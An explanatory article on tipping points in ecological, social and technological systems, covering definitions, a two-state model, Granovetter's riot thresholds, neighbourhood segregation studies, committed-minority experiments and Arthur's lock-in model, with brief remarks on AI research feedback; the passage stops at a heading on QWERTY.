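# Tipping points in social and technological systems, and how forecasts of the AI transition identify them

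## What is a tipping point?

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which change in a system feeds on itself and carries the system into a different state, where it tends to stay. For example, a chair tilted back slightly drops back onto its four legs, but past its balance point it falls faster and faster and stays down after the person stops pushing. Ecologists apply the term to clear lakes that turn murky and forests that become grassland, climate scientists to ice sheets and ocean currents, and social scientists to riots, segregation and the spread of new products. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now also use it for the moment when AI systems would do enough AI research to keep speeding up their own improvement. Researchers have disagreed about what qualifies as a tipping point for about as long as the term has been popular, so whether any of these cases counts depends on the definition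 used.

The mathematical idea behind tipping points is older than the phrase. *Defining tipping points for social-ecological systems scholarship* (Milkoreit, Hodbod and colleagues, 2018) traces it to papers from 1884 and 1885, one of them by the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, on bifurcations, in which a small change in a system's conditions alters the kind of behaviour the system shows. The phrase "tipping point" came later, from studies of American cities. In the 1950s the political scientist Morton Grodzins described white families quickly leaving a neighbourhood once the share of non-white residents had passed a certain level, and the economist Thomas Schelling later built models of the process. According to *What Do You Mean, ‘Tipping Point’?* (van Nes, Arani and colleagues, 2016), scholars used the phrase only for this process for decades. Then Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *The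 Tipping Point* (2000) applied it to fashions and crime rates, and climate scientists began using it from about 2005. By 2016 Milkoreit and colleagues could find 1,718 academic publications under the phrase, compared with 3,428 under "regime shift", ecologists' older name for a lasting jump from one state to another.

### Feedback, threshold, persistence

*Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent attempt at a common definition, with thirty authors from climate science, ecology and the social sciences. It defines a tipping point by three properties: self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold, and persistence. If one of these is weak or missing, the paper calls the change an important transition instead.

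Self-reinforcing feedback is a loop in which a change causes more of the same change. Many such loops are harmless, because each round adds less than the round before. The measure that matters is the loop gain, g, in

Δx(t+1) = g × Δx(t)

where Δx(t) is the change that round t adds. If g is 0.5, a push of 1 leads to a further 0.5, then 0.25, and the total never exceeds 2. If g is 1.1, every round is bigger than the last, and the change runs on after the original push has ended. Arctic sea ice is a good example of a loop that falls short. Abrams and colleagues cite data on which 1 °C of warming removes about 2.5 million square kilometres of ice, and the darker water left behind adds 0.3 to 0.5 °C of regional warming. That amounts to a gain of 0.3 to 0.5, so 1 °C from outside ends as roughly 1.4 to 2 °C, and there it stops. Early in an epidemic, by contrast, one patient may infect four others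 and those four sixteen. Even that loop has a limit, since the virus eventually runs short of people to infect.

At a threshold, a small additional change in conditions produces a large qualitative change in the system. Before that point, the system may respond only slightly or in proportion. Abrams and colleagues do not require the change to be fast on a human timescale. An ice sheet may take thousands of years to collapse, which is abrupt compared with the time it took to form.

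Persistence means that the new state stays when the cause goes away. Abrams and colleagues prefer the word to "irreversibility" because they require only that the system not go back by itself when conditions return to the level at which it tipped. A collapsed power grid counts because it stays down until engineers restore it. Persistence comes in degrees. No one can rebuild an ice sheet within any planning horizon, replacing a city's infrastructure takes decades, and the users of a messaging platform can move to another fairly quickly if they manage to move together. The strongest cases, where leaving has become very difficult or impossible even though a better state exists, are usually called lock-in.

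### A model with two stable states

One equation shows all three properties at work:

dx/dt = r + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system, such as how murky a lake is, on a scale with both negative and positive values. dx/dt is the speed at which x changes, and r stands for outside conditions, such as the amount of fertiliser washing into the lake. The term +x is self-reinforcing, since the higher x is, the faster it rises. The term −x³ limits this growth. It is negligible when x is near zero and dominates when x is far from zero in either direction.

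The system rests wherever dx/dt is zero. With r = 0, that happens at x = −1, 0 and 1. If x is nudged from −1 up to −0.9, dx/dt becomes −0.9 + 0.729 = −0.171, which is negative, so x falls back to −1. A state is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance, so −1 is stable, and so is 1. Zero is unstable, like the balance point of the chair. If x is moved from 0 to 0.1, dx/dt is about +0.1, so x keeps climbing until it reaches 1.

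Now raise r slowly, starting in the lower state, and solve for the resting places at each step.

| r | Lower stable state | Balance point | Upper stable state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | −0.88 | −0.21 | 1.09 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | −0.52 | 1.15 |
| 0.39 | none | none | 1.16 |

As r rises from 0 to 0.38, the system drifts gradually from −1 to −0.63, while the balance point moves down toward it. At the threshold, r = 2/(3√3) ≈ 0.385, the lower state and the balance point merge and vanish, leaving only the upper state. Raising r from 0.38 to 0.39 therefore moves the resting place from −0.63 to 1.16, nearly five times as far as all the earlier steps together.

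The feedback explains where the tipping point lies. The slope of the right-hand side is 1 − 3x². When x is below about −0.577, the slope is negative because the brake is stronger than the self-reinforcing term, so disturbances die out. Between −0.577 and 0.577, the self-reinforcing term is stronger, so the slope is positive and disturbances grow. Raising r pushes the system to the edge of this second range.

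The change persists when r is lowered again. At r = 0.38, x rested at −0.63 on the way up but now rests at 1.15, and at r = 0 it rests at 1. The system drops back to the lower state only when r falls below −0.385, although it tipped at +0.385. Between these two values, the system's state depends on its history as well as on r, which mathematicians call hysteresis.

A system can also tip without any rise in r. Van Nes and colleagues distinguish a change in conditions, which removes the state the system is in, from a change in the state itself, which pushes the system past the balance point while conditions stay the same. A fire or a severe winter can push a forest or an animal population past that point. In the equation, this takes a push of a little over 1 at r = 0, but a push of 0.11 is enough at r = 0.38. Real systems usually undergo both kinds of change, so a random shock tends to tip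 them some way before conditions reach the threshold.

A system can also tip because conditions change too fast. The equation above does not show this, because x stays in the lower state as long as r stays under 0.385, however fast r changes. *Key concepts*, a chapter of the Global Tipping Points Report 2023 (Lenton, Abrams and colleagues, 2023), gives the example of electricity blackouts. Grid controllers can switch on power stations to match a rise in demand, but if the same rise comes faster than they expect, the grid fails.

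A system that crosses the threshold briefly may not tip. At r = 0.39, x rises by only about 0.005 per unit of time as it passes −0.58. If r returns to 0.38 before x has risen past −0.52, x falls back to −0.63. Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox (2025) make this point about the climate in *Climate tipping is not instantaneous*, where the length of an overshoot matters as well as its height. This is one reason why there can still be time to act after a system crosses a threshold.

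### How definitions differ

Earlier definitions required more than the three properties, or fewer. Milkoreit and colleagues collected 71 papers and found 23 features in their definitions. Seventy-eight per cent of the ecology papers mentioned multiple stable states, and 60 per cent of the papers on linked social and ecological systems mentioned abruptness, but no discipline had a settled definition. The papers came from the reading of a group of mostly early-career researchers, so the percentages are a rough guide at best. Many of the 23 features were near-synonyms, and the reviewers reduced the most frequent ones to four conditions: more than one stable state, abruptness, feedbacks inside the system, and limited reversibility. They also found that only 11 of the 71 papers actually applied the mathematics of bifurcation theory. None of the 11 were in the social sciences, where "bifurcation"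 was used as a metaphor.

Van Nes and colleagues had instead argued that the mathematical definitions were too narrow, since someone watching a bank run or a forest fire can see that it is accelerating but can rarely tell which mathematical scenario is at work. They proposed using the term for any case in which self-reinforcing feedback drives accelerating change to a new state. By that definition, the panic after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008 is a tipping point. Under the 2026 test, one would also have to ask whether the financial system would have recovered unaided.

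Lenton and colleagues' definition falls between these two. They define a tipping point by change that becomes self-perpetuating beyond a threshold and has substantial, widespread effects, "frequently abrupt and often irreversible". They include "frequently" and "often" deliberately, to allow for slow cases, such as the Greenland ice sheet, and reversible ones. As a reversible case, the chapter describes how the extermination of wolves in Yellowstone National Park changed the whole ecosystem, and how their reintroduction tipped it back. This conflicts with the 2026 definition less than it seems to, because people had to reintroduce the wolves. The two definitions disagree only about a system that returns to its earlier state by itself once the pressure eases.

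The texts of 2018, 2023 and 2026 agree, but this is weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because Milkoreit is an author of all three and Lenton of the last two. Some risk researchers also use "tipping point" for changes that involve no feedback, such as the sea rising higher than a protective wall was built to withstand.

### Four hard cases

The three-property test is more useful on doubtful cases than on chairs.

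| Case | Self-reinforcing feedback | Threshold | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential growth | Yes | No | No |
| S-shaped adoption curve | Yes, early on | Not from the shape alone | Only if something locks the new state in |
| Milestone: AI writes most new code | Not from the figure alone | No | Not from the figure alone |
| Lake that turns murky | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Exponential growth, dx/dt = kx, is not tipping, though people often mistake it for tipping because it is purely self-reinforcing. The quantity takes the same time to double at every level, so no point on the curve differs in kind from any other. Where the curve seems to turn a corner on a chart depends on the scale of the vertical axis. The system does have a threshold at k = 0. An infection, for example, dies out when each patient infects fewer than one other person on average, and spreads when each infects more.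 Crossing this threshold changes the system's behaviour, but it happens before the steep part of the curve. The change is also not persistent in this simple form, because x shrinks again if k falls back below zero.

The S-shaped curve is harder to classify, because adoption can follow it with or without a tipping point. If x is the share of people who have adopted a product, the standard model is dx/dt = kx(1 − x), in which early adopters attract others until few are left to attract. Growth is fastest at 50 per cent, but that is not a tipping point, because any starting share above zero grows towards 100 per cent. Adding a factor gives dx/dt = kx(1 − x)(x − a). With a = 0.25, a share of 20 per cent falls towards zero, while a share of 30 per cent grows towards 100. Here 25 per cent is the critical mass, the share of adopters beyond which the rest follow without further pressure. From 30 per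 cent upward, however, this model produces much the same S-shaped curve as the standard one.

Abrams and colleagues are not quite consistent about thresholds. They hold that smartphone adoption had network feedbacks and lock-in but lacked the sharp threshold of real tipping, yet their table of examples lists electric cars as showing threshold behaviour on the basis of an "S-curve". The shape of the curve does not establish that there is a threshold. Their text contains a better argument for electric cars, the testable claim that whether adoption takes off depends on price, charging points, battery range, policy, petrol prices and what the neighbours drive.

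"AI writes most new code" is a milestone, meaning a level reached on some date, and reaching it need not involve any feedback or threshold. An observer chose 50 per cent because it is a round number, and nothing in programming changes as the share goes from 49 to 51. The share also doesn't show whether the change would persist or programmers would go back to writing code themselves if the tools became expensive or unreliable. There could well be feedback, since AI that writes code may speed up the research that produces better AI. But that loop could have a gain of 0.3 or 1.3 at the same share of code, and the gain needed for AI research to sustain its own acceleration is a separate question.

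Lake Veluwemeer in the Netherlands has all three properties. It stayed clear for years while farms and towns fed more nutrients into it. The nutrients eventually clouded the water so much that the plants on the lake bed no longer got enough light. Because plants keep water clear, their loss clouded it further, which killed more plants, and in the late 1960s the lake turned murky in a runaway change, as van Nes and colleagues recount. Murky water harms plants, which would otherwise clear it, and these two negative effects together form a self-reinforcing loop. Other loops help keep a lake murky. Dead algae enrich the sediment, low oxygen releases phosphorus from it, and the fish that come to dominate eat the tiny animals that would otherwise graze on the algae. Cutting nutrients back to the level at which the lake tipped is usually not enough to clear it, so managers have to cut them much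 further or dig out the sediment.

### The quarrel over the term

Some climate researchers would rather drop the phrase "tipping point". In *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) object first that the word "point" implies too much precision. Their main example is the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. A review put the threshold for its collapse between 1.4 and 8.0 °C of global warming. In some climate models, the circulation collapses in one run and survives in another under identical emissions. The two-state equation behaves the same way near r = 0.38 if one adds random shocks. Kopp and colleagues accept that the circulation may have more than one state, but deny that one can name the amount of warming that flips it.

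Kopp and colleagues also doubt that the phrase leads people to act, though the climate scientists who adopted it wanted to convey urgency. People act on threats that seem certain and close, whereas climate tipping points are uncertain and hard to recognise even while they happen. There is little direct evidence about the phrase's effect. A British survey found that people knew less about tipping points than about climate change in general, and had more doubt that society could respond to them. An experiment that compared a tipping-point forecast with a linear one found no significant difference in how controllable people thought climate change was, which supports neither side. Kopp and colleagues present their claims about fear and fatalism as hypotheses for others to test.

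Their third and most practical objection concerns the Paris Agreement's limit of 1.5 °C, a political target that many people, including participants in the negotiations, have taken for a physical threshold. If the world passes 1.5 °C and no visible catastrophe follows, scientists may lose credibility for a prediction they never made. Kopp and colleagues recommend stating separately whether a given change is abrupt, irreversible or self-amplifying.

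Others want to keep the idea but change the term. Gerrit Lohmann, a climate scientist at Germany's Alfred Wegener Institute, says on Helmholtz Klima's *Tipping points* page that he and many colleagues prefer "critical ranges", because a single point suggests a precision that research cannot provide. Random variation in weather and internal feedbacks can tip a system earlier or later than its average conditions would. He still finds the concept useful for showing how abruptly large changes can happen.

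Abrams and colleagues reply that the critics are right about fixed points and wrong about what follows. A threshold normally depends on several conditions at once, so it is a line or a surface. A common figure for the Amazon rainforest is that large-scale dieback becomes likely beyond 40 per cent deforestation. In their account the forest may survive 50 per cent under one combination of temperature, rainfall and fire, and collapse at 20 per cent under another. The two-state model shows how this works if one lets the strength of the feedback vary:

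dx/dt = r + sx − x³

The system now tips up at r = 2(s/3)^(3/2). This threshold is the familiar 0.385 when s = 1 but only 0.136 when s = 0.5, so a value of r that was safe before can now be well past it. When s is zero or negative, there is no threshold. Abrams and colleagues conclude that being unable to locate a threshold precisely is a reason for more caution, and they propose grading systems by how strongly each property shows instead of arguing over which systems count.

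This answers the objection about precision, provided that random shocks are included, since a surface alone does not explain why identical emissions give different outcomes. It does not address whether the phrase moves anyone to act. The two camps now nearly agree on practice, because grading each property separately is close to what Kopp and colleagues asked for. They still disagree about whether one term should cover ice sheets, lakes and electric cars. Abrams and colleagues give the critics some support on this point. In their comparison of system types, thresholds are weakest in social systems, where people can see a threshold coming and move it.

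## How does a small group tip a whole population?

In a population, the feedback behind a tipping point comes from people looking at what others are doing before they decide what to do themselves. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the classic account of this process in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He considered choices between two options whose advantages and drawbacks depend on how many other people have already chosen each one. Examples include workers deciding whether to strike, villagers deciding whether to use birth control, and listeners deciding whether to leave a dull lecture. His main example was a riot, which becomes safer to join as it grows because each rioter is less likely to be arrested.

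In Granovetter's model, each person has a threshold, the share of the group that must join before they will. An instigator has a threshold of zero and will riot even if no one else does. A cautious person may wait until 80 or 90 per cent have joined. Whether the crowd as a whole has a tipping point depends on how these thresholds are distributed.

### Two crowds that differ by one person

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the riot ends with one participant, because nobody is willing to join a single rioter.

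The average threshold is 49.50 in one crowd and 49.51 in the other, so a forecast based on average opinion would wrongly predict the same outcome for both. Granovetter warned against reasoning backwards, from what a group did to what its members wanted. Newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in one case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the other, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

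The general rule is

r(t+1) = F[r(t)]

where r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at step t, and F(x) is the share of people whose personal thresholds are x or lower. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r. The slope of F is the loop gain g from the previous section, because it gives the number of people whom one more rioter brings in. In the crowd with thresholds 0 to 99, each new rioter brings in exactly one more, so the gain is 1 all the way up, on the border between a riot that dies out and one that feeds on itself. This makes the full riot fragile. Granovetter and a colleague simulated crowds in which people gave more weight to their friends' behaviour than to strangers'. For most of the settings they tried, the crowd that should have rioted to the last person most often ended with a single rioter.

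Chance also affects whether a crowd riots. Suppose that the thresholds 0 to 99 are spread evenly over a whole city, and that each crowd is a random sample of 100 people from it. About 37 per cent of crowds will contain no instigator, and another 14 per cent will contain one instigator but nobody with threshold 1. Roughly half of all crowds will therefore produce at most a single broken window, while others drawn from the same population may turn into large riots.

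An even spread of thresholds is artificial, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve, keeping the average threshold at 25 per cent and changing only how widely people differed. When the standard deviation is about 12.2 or less, the riot never involves more than about six people. Just above that, it involves nearly everyone. Solving his equation for a few values also gives the critical mass, measured here as the share of the crowd already rioting.

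| Standard deviation of thresholds (average always 25) | Riot that starts by itself | Critical mass |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Nobody | 21% |
| 10 | 1% | 14% |
| 12 | 4% | 9% |
| 12.5 | Nearly everyone | None needed |

The average threshold is the same in every row, so a poll that measured only the average would miss the differences between them. The low end of the distribution, the people who act first, matters most. Granovetter found no obvious sociological reason for such a small change in the spread to have such a large effect. Mathematically, it happens because a stable state and a balance point merge and vanish, as they do in the two-state equation. His simple model leaves out persistence, however, because it does not allow for rioters going home.

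### Do neighbourhoods tip?

Granovetter took the idea of personal thresholds from Thomas Schelling, whose models of segregation date from 1971. *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence* (Easterly 2009) gives a numerical example of the basic model. Each white household leaves if the share of white neighbours falls below its personal minimum. White households have first choice of the homes, and non-white households take the rest. The minimums follow a bell curve with an average of 75 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 points, so the typical white household accepts a neighbourhood that is up to one-quarter non-white.

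The tipping point is then a white share of 86 per cent. If the share slips to 84 per cent, only 82 per cent of whites are still willing to stay. Once it falls to 82 per cent, only 75 per cent are willing, and the share then drops to 75, to 48 and to less than 1. A neighbourhood that starts at 88 per cent rises through 90 and 94 and settles at about 99. Almost complete segregation follows from preferences that most of these households would call moderate. But Schelling's result depends on how alike people are. If one-third of whites insist on at least 30 per cent white neighbours, one-third on 60 and one-third on 90, the model has three tipping points and four stable states, two of them mixed.

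In *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation* (2008), the economists Card, Mas and Rothstein looked for such thresholds in American census data from 1970 to 2000. Their version adds house prices. White and minority families bid for the same homes, and the amount whites will pay falls once the minority share passes some level. As minority demand rises, a mixed neighbourhood changes gradually until its mix is no longer stable, after which only an all-minority neighbourhood is stable. The data covered 36,000 to 40,000 census tracts per decade, each with about 4,000 people, in more than 100 metropolitan areas.

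The tipping share was unknown and could differ from city to city, so Card and his co-authors estimated it separately for each city and decade. With a "structural break" method, they chose the minority share at which a single step best fitted the changes in white population. With a "fixed point" method, they chose the share at which a tract's white population grew at the city's average rate. Such a search will find some break even in random data, so they searched in a random two-thirds of each city's tracts and measured the size of the break in the remaining third.

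| Decade | Average tipping share, fixed point | Average tipping share, structural break | Drop in white growth just past it (points, by method) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 11.9% minority | 9.0% minority | 12.1 and 10.4 |
| 1980s | 13.5% | 11.7% | 13.6 and 11.4 |
| 1990s | 14.5% | 14.0% | 7.3 and 9.3 |

The drop is the difference in ten-year white population change, as a percentage of a tract's starting population, between tracts just past the tipping share and tracts just short of it. It appeared in suburbs as well as central cities, and in tracts far from existing minority areas, which is evidence against explaining it only by a growing ghetto or a general move out of the city. Not every city showed a drop; in Pittsburgh in the 1980s, for example, white population change followed a smooth V with no jump. The two methods of locating the threshold agreed to within one percentage point in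 only about a third of cities, so its location is much less certain than its existence.

White flight is only part of what Card and colleagues measured. In fully built-up tracts during the 1990s, white growth dropped by 4.7 points and minority growth rose by the same amount, as one would expect when one family replaces another. In tracts with open land, most of the drop appeared as slower total growth. New construction fell, and white families who would otherwise have moved in did not. Rents barely changed at the tipping share.

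Easterly used the same census data and reached the opposite conclusion. Nearly 10 per cent of about 41,000 tracts lost at least 50 percentage points of white share between 1970 and 2000. But when he fitted a flexible curve to the change in white share at each starting level, he found no tipping point of Schelling's kind. Schelling's model implies that neighbourhoods above the threshold stay white or grow whiter. Instead, white share fell in mostly white neighbourhoods however white they had been, and it fell more there than in mixed ones. When Easterly allowed the curve to sit higher or lower in each of 202 metropolitan areas, only Johnson City, Tennessee, had a tipping point. Population density was by far the strongest predictor of change, and he thought the likely cause was a general movement of whites to the outer suburbs. Although he granted that Card and his co-authors had found local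 breaks, he argued that a break is necessary for tipping but does not prove it.

Part of the disagreement is about which model is being tested. Easterly tested a two-sided version, in which a neighbourhood moves to one extreme or the other. In Card's one-sided version, neighbourhoods below the threshold are stable and can slowly become more mixed, so a falling white share in very white areas does not contradict it. Card, Mas and Rothstein compared the two versions in a follow-up paper and found tipping to be one-sided, with neighbourhoods below the threshold attracting both white and minority residents.

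Easterly's method could also hide thresholds that differ between cities. His metropolitan adjustment moves the curve up or down but not sideways, so a single curve fitted to one city with a break at 5 per cent and another with a break at 20 per cent will look smooth. Even so, his basic equation hints at tipping, because the loss of white share is largest near the average tipping shares that Card and his co-authors found. Over thirty years, the equation gives a loss of about 16 points for an all-white tract, 28 points for one that was 85 per cent white, and 13 points for one that was half white.

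Their evidence for runaway change is weaker. They conclude that a neighbourhood past the threshold moves rapidly to a very high minority share, but in the 1990s the minority share rose only 3.4 percentage points more in tracts just past the threshold than in tracts just short of it. These data support the threshold well, but the case for the other two properties of a tipping point, feedback and persistence, depends more on theory.

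### Committed minorities in the laboratory

Census data cannot show what would have happened with a few more or fewer people in the minority. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which the researchers set that number. They recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired people at random and showed both the same picture of a face. Each person typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own pair's choices and did not know how large the group was. Every group soon settled on one name.

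The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. They ran five trials, each with two groups, one with a minority below 25 per cent and one with a minority of at least 25 per cent. In the groups below 25 per cent, an average of only 6 per cent of ordinary participants were using the new name at the end. With minorities of 25 to 27 per cent, between 72 and 100 per cent adopted it, and with 31 per cent everyone did. In one trial, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the minority that failed.

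A quarter of a group can overrule the rest because a few people switch by chance, and each one makes others more likely to switch. Centola and colleagues assume that people choose the name that would have earned them the most in their recent encounters, and they estimate that participants remembered about twelve. If 15 per cent of the group always uses the new name, the chance that someone met it in at least seven of the last twelve rounds is about 0.07 per cent. At 25 per cent the chance is about 1.4 per cent, twenty times as high. Below the critical mass, the occasional convert soon meets enough people using the old name to switch back, and in the experiment all the converts in the groups that did not tip eventually did so.

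The model puts the critical mass for large populations at 24.3 per cent, which agrees well with the experiment, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers estimated the memory length from the same participants. Ten groups are also too few to locate the threshold precisely. The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent and the smallest that succeeded was 25 per cent, and for short experiments the model is consistent with a threshold anywhere from 20 to 30 per cent. The published design also has no stage at which the confederates leave, though the new name would probably have survived their departure, since the payments would have held it in place as they had the old one.

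Money was the participants' only reason to keep the old name, but in real life people are often attached to a norm for other reasons. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied groups whose norm had become bad for them. Participants' preferences shifted gradually away from the norm, but anyone who broke it early was penalized for not conforming. A threshold model correctly predicted whether a group would abandon the norm in 96 per cent of cases. Many groups kept the harmful norm. This happened even when participants set the penalty themselves, because they set it too high. Most groups switched when measures helped people see that others would also gain from a change. A majority can therefore keep a norm it would be better off without if no large enough minority moves first.

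Andrea Baronchelli, who worked on the face-naming experiment, ran a similar one in 2025 with Ariel Flint Ashery and Luca Maria Aiello, using groups of language-model agents. The agents played a naming game in pairs and settled on shared conventions without central coordination. A large enough committed minority could overturn those conventions. The critical mass depended on which language model the agents ran on, so the share measured in human groups can't be used to predict the share a population of AI agents would need.

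### Why no single percentage carries over

Journalists and campaigners often quote the 25 per cent figure, and a stronger version of it appears in the academic literature. *Social tipping processes towards climate action* (Winkelmann, Donges and colleagues, 2022) cites the face-naming experiment, among others, for the statement that 20 to 30 per cent of a population can be enough to tip a whole society. Centola and colleagues wrote that they do not expect 25 per cent to be universal. Earlier estimates ranged from 10 per cent in simulations of language change to 30 or 40 per cent in studies of women in leadership positions.

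These percentages often refer to different things, even when they look comparable. The 25 per cent in the face-naming game are people who never give in. The 12 or 14 per cent in American cities are ordinary residents, and the people who tip are their white neighbours. In Granovetter's crowd, the critical mass is everyone already rioting, including those who joined only because others did. A movement that a quarter of the public supports in a poll has not met any of these conditions.

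The threshold also depends on conditions within each model. In the face-naming model, it is lower when people remember fewer than five encounters and higher when they remember more, though it stays well below half even when they remember over a hundred. In the researchers' calculations, adding a preference for the old convention raised the threshold only slightly, but that preference was a small mathematical bias, which is hardly the same as religious or political loyalty. In the table of crowds above, the critical mass ranges from 21 per cent down to 9 while average opinion stays the same, and the last row has no critical mass.

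Average attitudes carry some information about where a population tips. Card and his co-authors built an index of white attitudes to racial contact from survey answers and found that cities with more tolerant whites had higher tipping shares. They estimated that the difference in attitudes between Memphis, at the intolerant end, and San Diego, at the tolerant end, corresponds to a difference of about 7.5 points in the tipping share. But the standard deviation between cities was nearly 10 points. Opinion can also change far more than the threshold does. Easterly cites Gallup surveys in which the share of whites who said they would move if black people came to their neighbourhood "in great numbers" fell from 73 per cent in 1966 to 25 per cent in 1997. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, the average tipping share, estimated by the fixed-point method, rose from about 12 to 14.5 per cent.

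### What people can do that lakes cannot

Winkelmann and colleagues name four things that set social tipping apart from tipping in climate and ecosystems: human agency, the networks and institutions that connect people, different scales in space and time, and greater complexity. They drew the list from a literature review and a 2018 workshop of 25 experts in Cologne, so it is a framework for classifying cases and not a tested result. In their account, social tipping involves both self-reinforcing feedback and cascades through networks, and a small push can have a large effect only if the system is already in a critical condition.

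A lake responds only to the fertiliser already in it, but people also act on what they expect. A builder, for example, may stop putting up houses in a neighbourhood he thinks will decline. Card and his co-authors suggest this as a possible reason why construction fell so sharply past the tipping share while prices hardly moved. Expectations can also encourage a beneficial change, as they did when Andreoni's participants learned that others would benefit from it too.

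People can also organise to bring a threshold closer. Winkelmann and colleagues give the example of the FridaysForFuture school strikes, which they argue pushed the European political system towards a state in which a small event could shift climate policy. In the two-state equation, such a movement raises r, the outside conditions, and also pushes directly on x, the state of the system.

The network can change while a minority's influence is spreading. *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) describes groups in which every member could meet every other, so the minority's influence reached everyone equally. Real people choose whom to listen to, and in Granovetter's simulations a moderate number of friendships was enough to stop a riot or, less often, to enlarge one. Organised groups exploit the effect of these connections on influence.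 Centola and colleagues point to research on the 50 Cent Party, people whom the Chinese government is said to reward for posting anonymously on social media to steer discussion towards national pride and away from grievances. Neither other users nor a pollster counting opinions on the site could tell how many of the accounts they met belonged to a committed minority.

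## When does a technology's spread become hard to reverse?

In a crowd or a neighbourhood, the feedback comes from people seeing what others do. With a technology, each buyer can also make the product cheaper, better or more useful for the next one, which economists call increasing returns to adoption. W. Brian Arthur gave a simple illustration in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Cars arrive on an island all at once, and the drivers have no preference for either side of the road. If one side happens to get far enough ahead, the remaining drivers join it, and after that no driver gains by switching alone, even though neither side was better to begin with.

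### A lead of 21

Arthur's published model, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), applies the same idea to two technologies, A and B, that compete to replace an obsolete machine. Buyers arrive one at a time, and each must choose at once and keep the choice for good. Half of them, the R-type, prefer A. The other half, the S-type, prefer B. They arrive in random order. The economic historian Douglas Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, gives a version with numbers, where a and b are the numbers of people already using A and B:

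| Buyer | Gain from A | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | 10 + 0.1a | 8 + 0.1b |
| S-type | 8 + 0.1a | 10 + 0.1b |

At first the feedback is too weak to change anyone's choice, so all buyers follow their own taste and A's lead over B goes up or down by one with each arrival, like a running count of coin tosses. An S-type buyer switches to A only when 8 + 0.1a is more than 10 + 0.1b, which requires A to lead by more than 20. Suppose 81 people use A and 60 use B. The next S-type buyer gains 16.1 from A and 16.0 from B, and so chooses A. That widens the lead to 22, and from then on every buyer of either type chooses A. If B gets 21 ahead, every later buyer chooses B.

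An observer who knew every number in the table, but not the order of arrival, could be nearly certain that one technology would take the whole market without knowing which one. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats the lead as a random walk between two barriers, a standard problem in the theory of gambling. With barriers at +21 and −21, the chance that A wins from a lead of d is (d + 21)/42.

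| A's lead | Chance that A wins | Average number of further buyers before lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 441 |
| 5 | 62% | 416 |
| 10 | 74% | 341 |
| 15 | 86% | 216 |
| 20 | 98% | 41 |

At the start, a forecaster can do no better than chance. A forecaster who waits until A leads by 20 will almost always be right, but will have little time left to use the forecast.

In this model, no fixed market share marks the point of lock-in, so share is a poor guide to how close the threshold is. A lead of 21 sales gives A 100 per cent of the market after 21 sales, 57 per cent after 141, and 52 per cent after 441.

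Timing also matters for policy in this model. If a government pays 0.5 to each buyer of B from the first sale, A needs a lead of 26 sales to win and B needs 16, so B's chance rises from 50 to 62 per cent. If the government waits until A leads by 100, S-type buyers gain 8 more from A than from B, and a subsidy of 0.5 has no effect. The subsidy needed to bring them back to B grows by 0.1 with every further sale of A.

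Arthur also considered technologies whose value falls as more people use them. For example, hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as engineers run out of good sites for dams. Buyers then favour whichever technology has fewer users, and the market settles at an even split regardless of the order in which buyers arrive.

### Which feedbacks make leaving costly

The 0.1 in Arthur's table can represent several mechanisms. All of them can make a technology spread, but only some make it hard to abandon.

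| Feedback | Why use leads to more use | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Makers improve the product and cut its cost with experience | Little for the buyer, though rivals lack the experience |
| Scale | Makers spread fixed costs over more units | Little for the buyer, and the advantage shrinks if sales fall |
| Network effects | Each user has more people to connect or trade with | High for one user alone, much lower if everyone moves together |
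| Complementary investment | Other firms build equipment and services that fit | High, and lasting where new parts must match old ones |
| Habit and skill | Training and experience favour the familiar product | Each user must retrain |

Railways show how the last three feedbacks can preserve an early choice. George Stephenson, who built the early British lines, had worked on a coal tramway with rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, and he kept that width. Engineers have usually thought a broader track better. But trains and track must fit each other, railways rarely replace both at once, and each new line gained by matching its neighbours. As Puffert recounts, over half the world's railway routes still use Stephenson's width, although none of the original equipment is still in use. Spain has a different gauge, which has become more of a burden as its trade with the rest of Europe has grown. An estimated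 conversion cost of 5 billion dollars has deterred it from changing.

Learning works differently. If a subsidy helps a manufacturer find a cheaper process, the manufacturer keeps that knowledge after the subsidy ends. The product stays cheaper to make, but that doesn't stop buyers from switching to something better.

### Does QWERTY show lock-in to an inferior technology?

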